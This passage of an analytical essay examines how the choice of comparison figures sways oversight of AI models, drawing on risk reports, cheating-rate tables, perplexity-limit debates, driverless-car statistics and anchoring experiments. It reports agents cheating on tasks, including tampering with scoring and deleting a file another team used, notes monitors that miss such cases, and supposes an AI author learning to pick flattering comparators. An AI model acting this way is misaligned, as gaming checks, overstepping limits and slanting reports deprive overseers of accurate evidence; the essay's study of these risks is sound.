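Drift and selection are worse together. Suppose three successive products have failure rates of 1, 1.1 and 0.8 percent, and the rule again allows a rate 10 percent higher than the comparator's. If applicants have to use the latest product as the comparator, the next one's failure rate can be at most 0.88 percent. If they can use any earlier product, they can choose the second, which raises the limit to 1.21 percent. Under the second rule, the limit rises whenever a new product is worse than all the earlier ones, and it never falls.

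One remedy is to keep the comparator fixed. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* proposes that a network of hospitals test new antibiotics against the same high-quality treatment. In the earlier calculation, this would hold all six new treatments to a failure rate of 1.1 percent. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the original trials in which the comparator beat a placebo, not only on its result in a more recent comparison.

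A fixed comparator can become outdated, though. If better treatments appear, matching the original treatment is no longer much of an achievement, and doctors may be unwilling to give it to patients in a trial. Someone then has to choose a new comparator, and the limit will depend on who chooses and which products are allowed.

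## Comparison models and past error rates in AI oversight

An AI developer reporting on a new model can compare it with the developer's own earlier models, a rival's models, people, or a level fixed in advance. Developers mostly choose the comparison themselves, but a few rules make another model the standard, much as many new medical devices are compared with existing ones under American law.

### What developers compare their models with

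In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. In it, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a 65 percent lower rate of false factual claims than an earlier model, o3. But o3 had been unusually prone to such errors. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, OpenAI had measured a rate of 33 percent for o3 and 16 percent for the older o1.

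OpenAI used different tests in the two documents, so they don't show how GPT-5 compared with o1. GPT-5 replaced o3, which made o3 the obvious model to compare it with, so OpenAI didn't need to search for a flattering one. Still, a reader who saw only the 65 percent figure couldn't tell how much of the improvement just reversed an earlier decline.

Developers also choose which tests to report. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, companies have stopped publishing scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent on it in 2025, 46 points above GPT-3's score in 2020 but only 1.5 points above GPT-4o's in 2024. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so there was little room to improve, and dropping the test was reasonable. But if developers keep dropping tests once scores level off, their reports will mostly contain tests on which new models look much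 better than old ones.

Developers can also cite past models as evidence that a new one is safe. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives four reasons to think that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims or tendencies their developers did not intend) that nobody has noticed. The first is Anthropic's experience with earlier models. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If that happened, the record of earlier models would still be accurate, but it would be poor evidence about the new one.

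Google's approach depends less on comparison with a previous model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against critical capability levels, which describe abilities that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A level fixed in advance doesn't become more lenient because the previous model was bad, but comparison models can still influence the choice of level. Developers can also revise these levels. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its two 2026 risk reports, so a reader comparing their conclusions has to check whether the thresholds changed as well as whether the models did.

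A developer's strongest model may not be public. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes charts that Anthropic published in December 2026. The charts include three unreleased models, the newest of which scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. An overseer who hears that a system is "only slightly better than the best public model" should therefore ask how it compares with the unreleased ones.

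### The same 8 percent beside two other rates

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much choice there can be among accurate figures. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

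Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which six of them cheated.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (lowest of the 20) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (highest of the 20) | 62.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as the model that cheated least and about an eighth as often as the model that cheated most. This comparison is an illustration, not an allegation that Google or anyone else has quoted these rates selectively.

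Suppose an overseer has to estimate how often a typical agent cheats, and would guess 10 percent without a reference number. If the overseer gives the reference number a weight of 25 percent, hearing 0.8 percent lowers the estimate to 7.7 percent, while hearing 62.8 percent raises it to 23.2 percent. If the overseer also has to judge whether Neon's own rate of 8 percent is good, contrast pushes that judgment away from the reference number, so 8 percent looks bad beside 0.8 percent and good beside 62.8 percent.

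The overseer, who had 5 percent in mind, then sets a limit. Judges gave weights of about 10 percent to very distant numbers, such as Canada's damage cap and the award from a television case. With that weight, the low comparator reduces the overseer's limit to 4.6 percent, which Neon fails, and the high one raises it to 10.8 percent, which Neon passes. A weight of just over 5 percent on the high comparator is enough for Neon to pass.

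The two comparators have such unequal effects because rates can't fall below zero. The low one is 4.2 points below the overseer's limit, while the high one is 57.8 points above it. When a tolerable rate is close to zero, someone who wants a lenient limit can usually find true numbers farther from that rate than someone who wants a strict one.

The rates are documented, but how overseers react to them is inferred from studies of courtrooms and prediction games. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the comparator shown to people who set limits for AI systems. Overseers with technical training and access to the full table might give the extreme rates no weight at all. Changing a limit in response to a comparator can also be reasonable. If the best model cheats in only 0.8 percent of runs, a low rate is achievable, which is a good reason to demand one.

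"Ten times" is also less certain than it looks. Faisal notes that the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were 1.6 percent instead of 0.8, Neon's rate would be five times as high, and if it were 0.4 percent, Neon's would be twenty times as high. An error of less than a percentage point in the highest rate would barely change "an eighth". Dividing by a small number can therefore exaggerate a difference that the test measured poorly.

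A developer could choose a different test as well as a different model for comparison. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan lists eight results for Neon. If each of those tests covered 20 models, a developer could make 152 accurate comparisons between Neon and one other model on one test. Gray Swan publishes every result, so an overseer can look up any that a developer leaves out. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to developers.

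Comparing rates from different testers is riskier. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to find cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly says that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about a model's behavior. If a model cheats in 8 percent of runs and a monitor catches half of those cases, the measured rate is 4 percent. A developer could then compare that 4 percent with another tester's 8 percent and appear to have halved the cheating.

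### Rules that refer to other models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers that sign it compare a new model with a "safe reference model". If the new model is about as safe or safer for a particular risk, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to test for that risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know it well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous capability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would make the new model more dangerous.

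This comparator is binding, and the developer proposes it. Accepting models already on the market resembles the American rule for devices sold before May 1976. Unlike the device rules, the Code bars a model from being a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An overseer can therefore reject a bad comparator, whereas the FDA may have to accept a device its manufacturer has recalled. The limit on capability scores should also slow the drift that repeated comparison can cause, though how much depends on what counts as minor.

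The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

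The last condition allows safeguards to weaken slowly. If the least careful developer's safeguards stop 60 percent of attacks, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with safeguards that stop 65 percent, even if it had previously required 95. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it also compares the risk under OpenAI's weaker safeguards with the risk that already exists because of the rival.

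Comparisons of this kind measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what is already available. Without that baseline, almost any capable technology can look alarming. If a model gives someone dangerous instructions that a search engine would also have found, restricting the model does little to protect anyone. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made an influential case for measuring marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which discusses models that anyone can download. They found that existing research was too limited to show how much risk these models added.

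The difficulty is in choosing the baseline, which is the question in the title of a 2025 paper by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps toward a biological attack, with and without access to a model. Suppose 10 percent succeed with only a search engine, 30 percent when they also have last year's best model, and 35 percent when they have the new model instead. The new model raises the success rate by 25 percentage points compared with a search engine alone, but by 5 points compared with last year's model.

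Both figures are useful. The 5-point figure estimates what would change if the developer withheld only this model while last year's stayed available. The 25-point figure is a better guide to whether society needs stronger defences. A regulator who controls access to every model also needs the larger figure. Otherwise, five developers with equally dangerous models could each correctly say that withdrawing theirs would change nothing because the other four are available, even though withdrawing all five might change a great deal.

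### The dispute over perplexity

A common measure of capability could in principle replace comparisons that each developer picks for itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity as such a measure, both to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

A language model first learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *pretraining loss* is the average of −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and for both, lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

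*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to pass a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

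Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss, which the news site oaoage summarises in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good results. Second, developers can change the loss figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. Third, a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

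Kaplan's evidence for the first drawback includes four OpenAI models. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's own measure, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the most advanced of the four on loss, but o3 is well ahead of it on the index. An overseer using only loss would see almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3, although they are 22 points apart on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

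Kaplan chose these examples, and they show that loss can miss large gains, not that it usually does. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete. Anthropic's index also depends on choices. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the underlying method, which puts many tests on a common scale of difficulty and can score a model from any subset of them, so models that took different tests can be compared. But if a model is much better at coding than at other things, a subset full of coding tests will still inflate its score.

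Losses from different companies aren't directly comparable, partly because each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Two hypothetical models might predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

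A common test set would help further. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could make one fairly easily, but in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* they worry more about gaming. A developer could train a highly capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing one. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler version, and it may not be clear which unusual training methods count as gaming. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because even an incomplete limit would slow development and developers could amend it.

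Even when people agree on a measure, the choice of comparison period affects how fast progress looks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines OpenAI's figures. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If OpenAI's next model lowered it by 0.05, the company could accurately describe this as more than two years of progress at the old pace or less than four months at the new one.

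Some thresholds depend on the choice of reference period. In a March 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic defined one threshold for automated AI research as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, within a single year. Because the reference period is fixed, the threshold doesn't rise as progress speeds up. If the comparison were always with the previous two years, a pace that once triggered the threshold would soon count as normal.

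Kaplan would measure general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one if crossing the threshold on any one of them triggers a response. But if a developer can choose which measure to emphasise, adding measures gives it more comparisons to choose from.

### METR's review of Anthropic's conclusion

METR has also examined whether developers' evidence supports their conclusions. Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, after rating it very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low but gave a different main reason. They thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and put less trust in the company's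 safeguards and alignment training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

If past models were harmless because Anthropic trained them well, their record is good evidence about the next model, which will have similar training. But if they were harmless because they lacked the ability to do much damage, the record becomes less relevant each time the models improve. An overseer who checked only whether earlier models had caused a catastrophe could not tell which explanation was correct.

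The review had its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not check it against Anthropic's underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and after reading them the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The overseer with the 7 percent figure needs this kind of outside check on what a developer has left out.

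METR had more access for its next review. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive private data about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, as Milgrom's argument about missing data requires, but they don't know which conclusions it would support. METR did take the missing evidence into account in its stated conclusions.

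METR sometimes disagrees with the reports it reviews. In *METR's Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, it found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. For the August report, *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A report can therefore be right that risk is low even when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold that is supposed to trigger action.

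An outside body can also make the comparison itself. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. If one assessor covers several companies over the same weeks, no company can choose which rival or which of its own past periods it is compared with.

### Which human drivers?

Developers of driverless cars usually compare them with human drivers, and the result depends partly on which drivers and which crashes they count. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in four American cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Although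 the researchers worked for Waymo, they compared its cars with human driving in the same areas rather than with a national average.

The type of road can greatly change such a comparison. Suppose human drivers crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 400,000 miles on city streets. If they drive equally far on both, they crash once every 667,000 miles overall. A system that drives only on motorways, and is exactly as safe there as a human driver, will crash once every 2 million miles, so it will look three times as safe as the average driver.

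Tesla's figures for Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, raise this problem. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and gave a US average of one per 702,000 miles, which makes Autopilot look nine times as safe. Tesla drivers who weren't using it had one crash per 993,000 miles, which reduces the ratio to 6.4. This second comparison removes some of the advantage of newer cars and different owners, but people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, so neither ratio isolates the effect of the software.

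Severity matters because minor crashes by human drivers are less likely to reach the police. America's road safety agency has estimated that about 32 percent of crashes with injuries and 60 percent of those with only damage go unreported. If police recorded 1,000 injury crashes by human drivers, there were probably about 1,470. Driverless cars with 300 such crashes over the same distance would have 70 percent fewer than the police count but 80 percent fewer than the corrected one. The correction favours the company, but it also makes the comparison fairer if the company reports all of its own crashes.

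In a December 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had two bodily injury liability claims over 25.3 million miles, while average human-driven cars would have had about 26, a reduction of 92 percent. The reduction was still 90 percent when compared with only recent models, which have better safety technology. An overseer has good reason to trust a result more when it changes little under a harder comparison.

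A regulator who requires driverless cars to beat the average driver sets a much lower standard than one who requires them to beat a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 2022, Waymo researchers simulated how the company's system and a model of this ideal driver would have handled reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona. Waymo's system avoided 75 percent of the crashes and the ideal driver avoided 62.5 percent. The original drivers had by definition avoided none, so a sober, attentive person would also have had most of the system's advantage over them.

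### When an AI system picks the comparison

AI already helps prepare these documents. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a review by Claude, its own model. However, reviewing a finished assessment is very different from choosing the evidence in it. We can only infer what would happen if a developer let an AI system draft the whole report, including the comparisons.

Such a system could search far more comparisons than a person would. In the earlier example, the correct discount for the largest of five past error rates was 2.3 points. For the largest of a hundred, it would be about 5 points, so an overseer who assumed there were only five would subtract less than half of what they should. The system could also help the overseer by listing every comparison it found.

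The overseer would also find it harder to guess which way an AI author's choice of comparators leans. People infer a human author's interests from their job, and a developer's employee plainly wants the model approved. An AI system has no salary tied to the approval, and the developer may not have asked it to make the model look good. But if training rewarded it for drafts that the developer's staff liked, it could have learned to prefer flattering comparators. The staff might then sincerely tell the overseer that nobody had cherry-picked the figures.

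## Experiments with AI advice and AI readers of numbers

Overseers may receive both estimates from AI systems and figures about those systems. Some reviewers who check a developer's figures are now AI models. Researchers have tested how people use an AI's estimates, how they react to true statements about its accuracy, and whether numbers in a prompt influence a model's answers.

### Professionals who see an AI's estimate

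Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, because genetic tests only work if there are enough of them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to do this for 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants saw the same images again with an AI's estimates. The estimates came from a working system, and nobody had picked them to influence the answers. They were very accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

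The participants' final answers reflected a weight of about 0.44 on the AI's figure and about 0.55 on their own earlier estimate. The history students in Yaniv's experiment gave other students' advice a weight of only 0.27. But 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because the participants looked at each image again, and both their new impression and the AI's figure tended to be close to the truth. An expert who ignored the AI would still have seemed to give it some weight.

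The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, but its effect on decisions was less encouraging. One common genetic test needs at least 25 percent tumor cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading result. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, a participant switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Some participants would probably have changed their minds without the AI, but these cases show that a number can improve estimates on average and still do harm near a threshold.

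Half the assessments had a ten-second countdown, which raised the weight participants gave the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring, but the extra weight may have been sensible. When participants worked without the AI, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. If 0.41 was the correct weight without a countdown, the general formula for combining two estimates would give about 0.47 with one.

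Studies of radiologists have found both too much trust in AI and too little. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of cancer risk. The researchers deliberately made the AI's suggested rating wrong for 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

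In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists instead received an AI's probability for each diagnosis and learned that these probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the diagnoses were correct. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), many radiologists replaced confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments. Radiologists and the AI together did so badly that Agarwal and colleagues recommended leaving many cases entirely to one or the other.

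The findings of the two studies could both hold for the same radiologists. One study planted errors, which shows how often people follow bad advice, while the other used a reliable AI, which gave them many chances to reject good advice. Both groups seem to have lacked a way to tell which of the AI's numbers deserved trust.

### Why an adviser might exaggerate

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a game in which 69 students acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They made their own forecasts first, then saw recommendations, all of which the researchers had written in advance. They gave a weight of 0.65 to recommendations labelled as coming from the city's AI system, and 0.55 to those labelled as coming from a personal AI or a human expert. The differences between sources could easily be due to chance, and each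 source came with different tasks.

The paper also models an adviser that wants the final decision to reach a particular value and knows that people move only part of the way toward advice. The adviser's best strategy is to recommend something more extreme than the value it wants. In the benefits system example, an overseer who starts at 2 percent and gives the reference number a weight of 40 percent will reach 4 percent only if the number is 7 percent. At a weight of 25 percent, the number would have to be 10 percent. The adviser in the model can recommend any number, whereas a truthful developer can quote only rates that its systems had, although a long list of past versions gives the developer more rates to choose from.

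### Two defensible scores for the same applicant

The experiment that most resembles a choice among accurate figures took place at a selective American university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues describe two models that predicted each applicant's chance of admission from past decisions. The models were about equally accurate, but for 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants they gave different scores on a scale of 1 to 10, about 2 points apart on average. The researchers randomly chose which score admissions officers saw.

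Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score made little difference. But the effect could still matter, because only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted. An increase of 0.42 points is roughly a tenth of that rate, and the margin of error runs from a slight decrease to a relative increase of about a quarter.

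Still, the officers didn't treat the score as a decision. They also had essays, recommendation letters and the applicant's school record, and the university had told them to use the score only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. An overseer with one past error rate and little else to go on may be easier to influence. Unlike the developer's 7 percent, the scores the officers saw were picked at random, so the choice could not consistently favor anyone.

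Many American judges see a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, and *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges who received one such assessment followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. As with the probation officers' recommendations, agreement alone doesn't show that the assessment influenced the judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes an experiment in Wisconsin that could measure the assessment's influence, because the judge received it in only a random subset of cases. Lee and colleagues report that providing the assessment had little overall effect on decisions. But they also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences, although judges were lenient toward young defendants with high scores.

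### Before or after forming a view

In experiments with human advice, making a guess first protected people from extreme suggestions. Guessing first may help less when the adviser is a good AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customized version of GPT-4 either from the start of a case or only after writing down their own diagnosis. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85 percent on average, and those who made their own diagnosis first scored 82 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the AI, doctors scored 75 percent.

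On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher than those who used it after forming their own view. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors it helped, so relying on it heavily usually made sense. The result suggests that forming a view first can lower scores when the advice is good. But these doctors gave diagnoses rather than numbers, and nobody had selected the AI's advice to mislead them, so the result doesn't show that order is harmless when the advice is bad.

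Ordinary anchors seem to have a stronger effect when people see them before the background information for a question. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), some people saw a number before this information and others saw it afterwards. Estimates were closer to the number when it came first. Their distance from it averaged 51 percent of the distance between the number and the truth, compared with 68 percent when the number came second.

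Advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice but only 1 percent of the time with it, although the advice was usually wrong. With higher financial stakes, people who received advice still declined only 7 percent of the time. For an overseer, declining to answer could mean refusing to set a limit until the developer provides more data. If a past error rate has the same effect as AI advice, it could encourage overseers to set a limit when they should ask for the other rates.

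### Telling people how accurate an AI is

A model's true accuracy rate is also a reference number, and the developer often supplies it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people trusted a model more when they were told it had a higher accuracy rate, but that this effect could change once they saw how well the model did in practice. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also tested the effect of the model's confidence in each prediction. Both stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than confidence on whether people followed the model.

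In a later study, *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked people to decide on loan applications before and after seeing an AI's advice. Some participants also received an analogy that explained the AI's accuracy. The results suggest that understanding the rate better doesn't necessarily help people rely on the AI better or make better decisions.

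In the largest recent test, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026, *Learning from an Unknown DGP*) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each one, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether an AI rated "over" or "under" as more likely, and could then revise their answer. Half the participants learned that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time and that this was "better than most humans", while the rest learned nothing about its accuracy.

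Telling participants how accurate the AI was barely changed how far they revised their answers. At the end, informed participants thought the AI had been right 68 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent among the uninformed. Those who had been told the correct figure, 76 percent, evidently didn't fully believe it or had forgotten it. But the uninformed guess was already fairly close, so the information could not have changed beliefs by much.

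Both groups underused the AI in uncertain cases. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the person in a photograph is over 21, and the AI's answer is "over". The AI gave that answer for 83 percent of people who were over 21 and 30 percent of those who weren't. If its errors were independent of the participant's, the probability should rise to 69 percent, an increase of 24 points. Participants in this position raised it by only about 8 points. The errors weren't fully independent, since both judgments were based on the same photograph, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. After seeing the AI's advice, participants were on the right side of 50 percent for 66 percent of the photographs, so they would have done much better by copying the AI.

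Participants revised their estimates more when they had been almost certain and the AI contradicted them. Those who had given a probability of 10 percent or less raised it from 2.5 to 31.8 percent on average after the AI said "over". If their initial estimates are taken at face value, the average should have risen to only about 7 percent. But participants were often wrong when they were confident, so a large revision may have been wise.

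Disclosing an AI's accuracy seems to matter more when the AI is worse than people expect. In an experiment described in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to identify which of several people in a transcript was telling the truth, with help from an AI that was right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. Participants who relied on a poor AI without knowing its accuracy did worse than they would have alone, and telling them its accuracy removed the harm. A low accuracy rate is therefore especially useful to readers, but developers also have the most reason to leave it out.

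An AI tested on one set of photographs has several accuracy rates, all of them correct. The AI in Kovach and colleagues' experiment was right about 76 percent of the photographs overall, 83 percent of those of people over 21 and 70 percent of those of people under 21. It was right 73 percent of the time when it said "over" and 80 percent of the time when it said "under". A seller could truthfully quote the 83 percent to a bar owner who wants to know how far to trust an "over". But that is the share of people over 21 whom the AI identifies correctly, and the bar owner needs the share of people the AI calls "over" who are over 21, which is 73 percent.

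None of these studies isolates the effect of showing a comparison alongside the rate. Kovach and colleagues told the same participants both the 76 percent rate and how it compared with human performance, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The Danish and American studies of school and unemployment figures remain better evidence that a comparison changes how people judge the same result.

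### Language models that read numbers

Tests of anchoring in language models usually copy the experiments on people. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), for example, a model must first say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then estimate the number. Most of these tests use invented figures, so they measure susceptibility to numbers in general rather than to true numbers that someone has selected.

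The size of the effect varies widely between models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* measures anchoring on a logarithmic index, where 0 means the numbers had no effect and 1 means the estimates differed by the same ratio as the numbers. The high number was always 2.25 times the low one. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the index for numbers labelled as random was 0.95, so its estimates were more than twice as high after the high number as after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, the index was 0.04, so its estimates differed by about 3 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also showed small average effects.

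The stronger models may have resisted anchoring partly because they already knew the answers. The questions had factual answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of them that the study dropped its main anchoring tests for those models. A model proposing a tolerable error rate for a new system can't recall the answer, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would resist a developer's figure.

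Models should give more weight to numbers from reliable sources, but the models in the study showed no common pattern when the same numbers came with a "reliable reference source" label instead of a random one. They did distinguish between sources in a task that asked which of two options was better for someone. A label that the researchers said they had assigned at random often had little effect, while an informed adviser's recommendation changed the answers by more than 5 percentage points in every model. A developer's employee could look like an informed adviser to a model that doesn't consider the employee's interests.

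Evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. The same paper reviews two studies in which reasoning models anchored less, one on general questions and one on price negotiations. In a third study, by Lou and Sun, stronger GPT models anchored even when the researchers asked them to reason step by step or to ignore the number. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B, whose index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but increased it in gpt-oss-120b, whose index rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

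Telling models to ignore information may also make them overcorrect. In a separate experiment, models estimated the probability of an event, either without knowing the outcome or after learning that the event had occurred. When told to set the outcome aside, three of the models gave the event a slightly lower probability than they had without knowing the outcome. The cause is unclear, but if they were overcorrecting, a model that tries to discount a developer's figure could also set too strict a limit.

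Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced which internal connections led small Qwen and Llama models to favor the answer that matched an irrelevant number over the correct one. High and low numbers seemed to work through much the same connections. The important connections differed more between a base model and the version trained to follow instructions, so a repair designed for one might not work in the other.

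The trial with doctors produced the most troubling result for AI systems that review other AI systems. When doctors entered their own diagnoses along with the case, the AI was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When the AI had not seen a doctor's diagnoses, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3 percent of the time. The model was a version of GPT-4, so newer ones may do better. But an AI reviewer that receives a developer's risk rating along with the evidence could similarly produce agreement that looks like independent confirmation.

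### Do models select the true figures that suit them?

No published experiment appears to test whether a model with a stake in the reader's conclusion chooses which true numbers to present in order to influence that conclusion. The closest results concern true statements in general, or outright denials.

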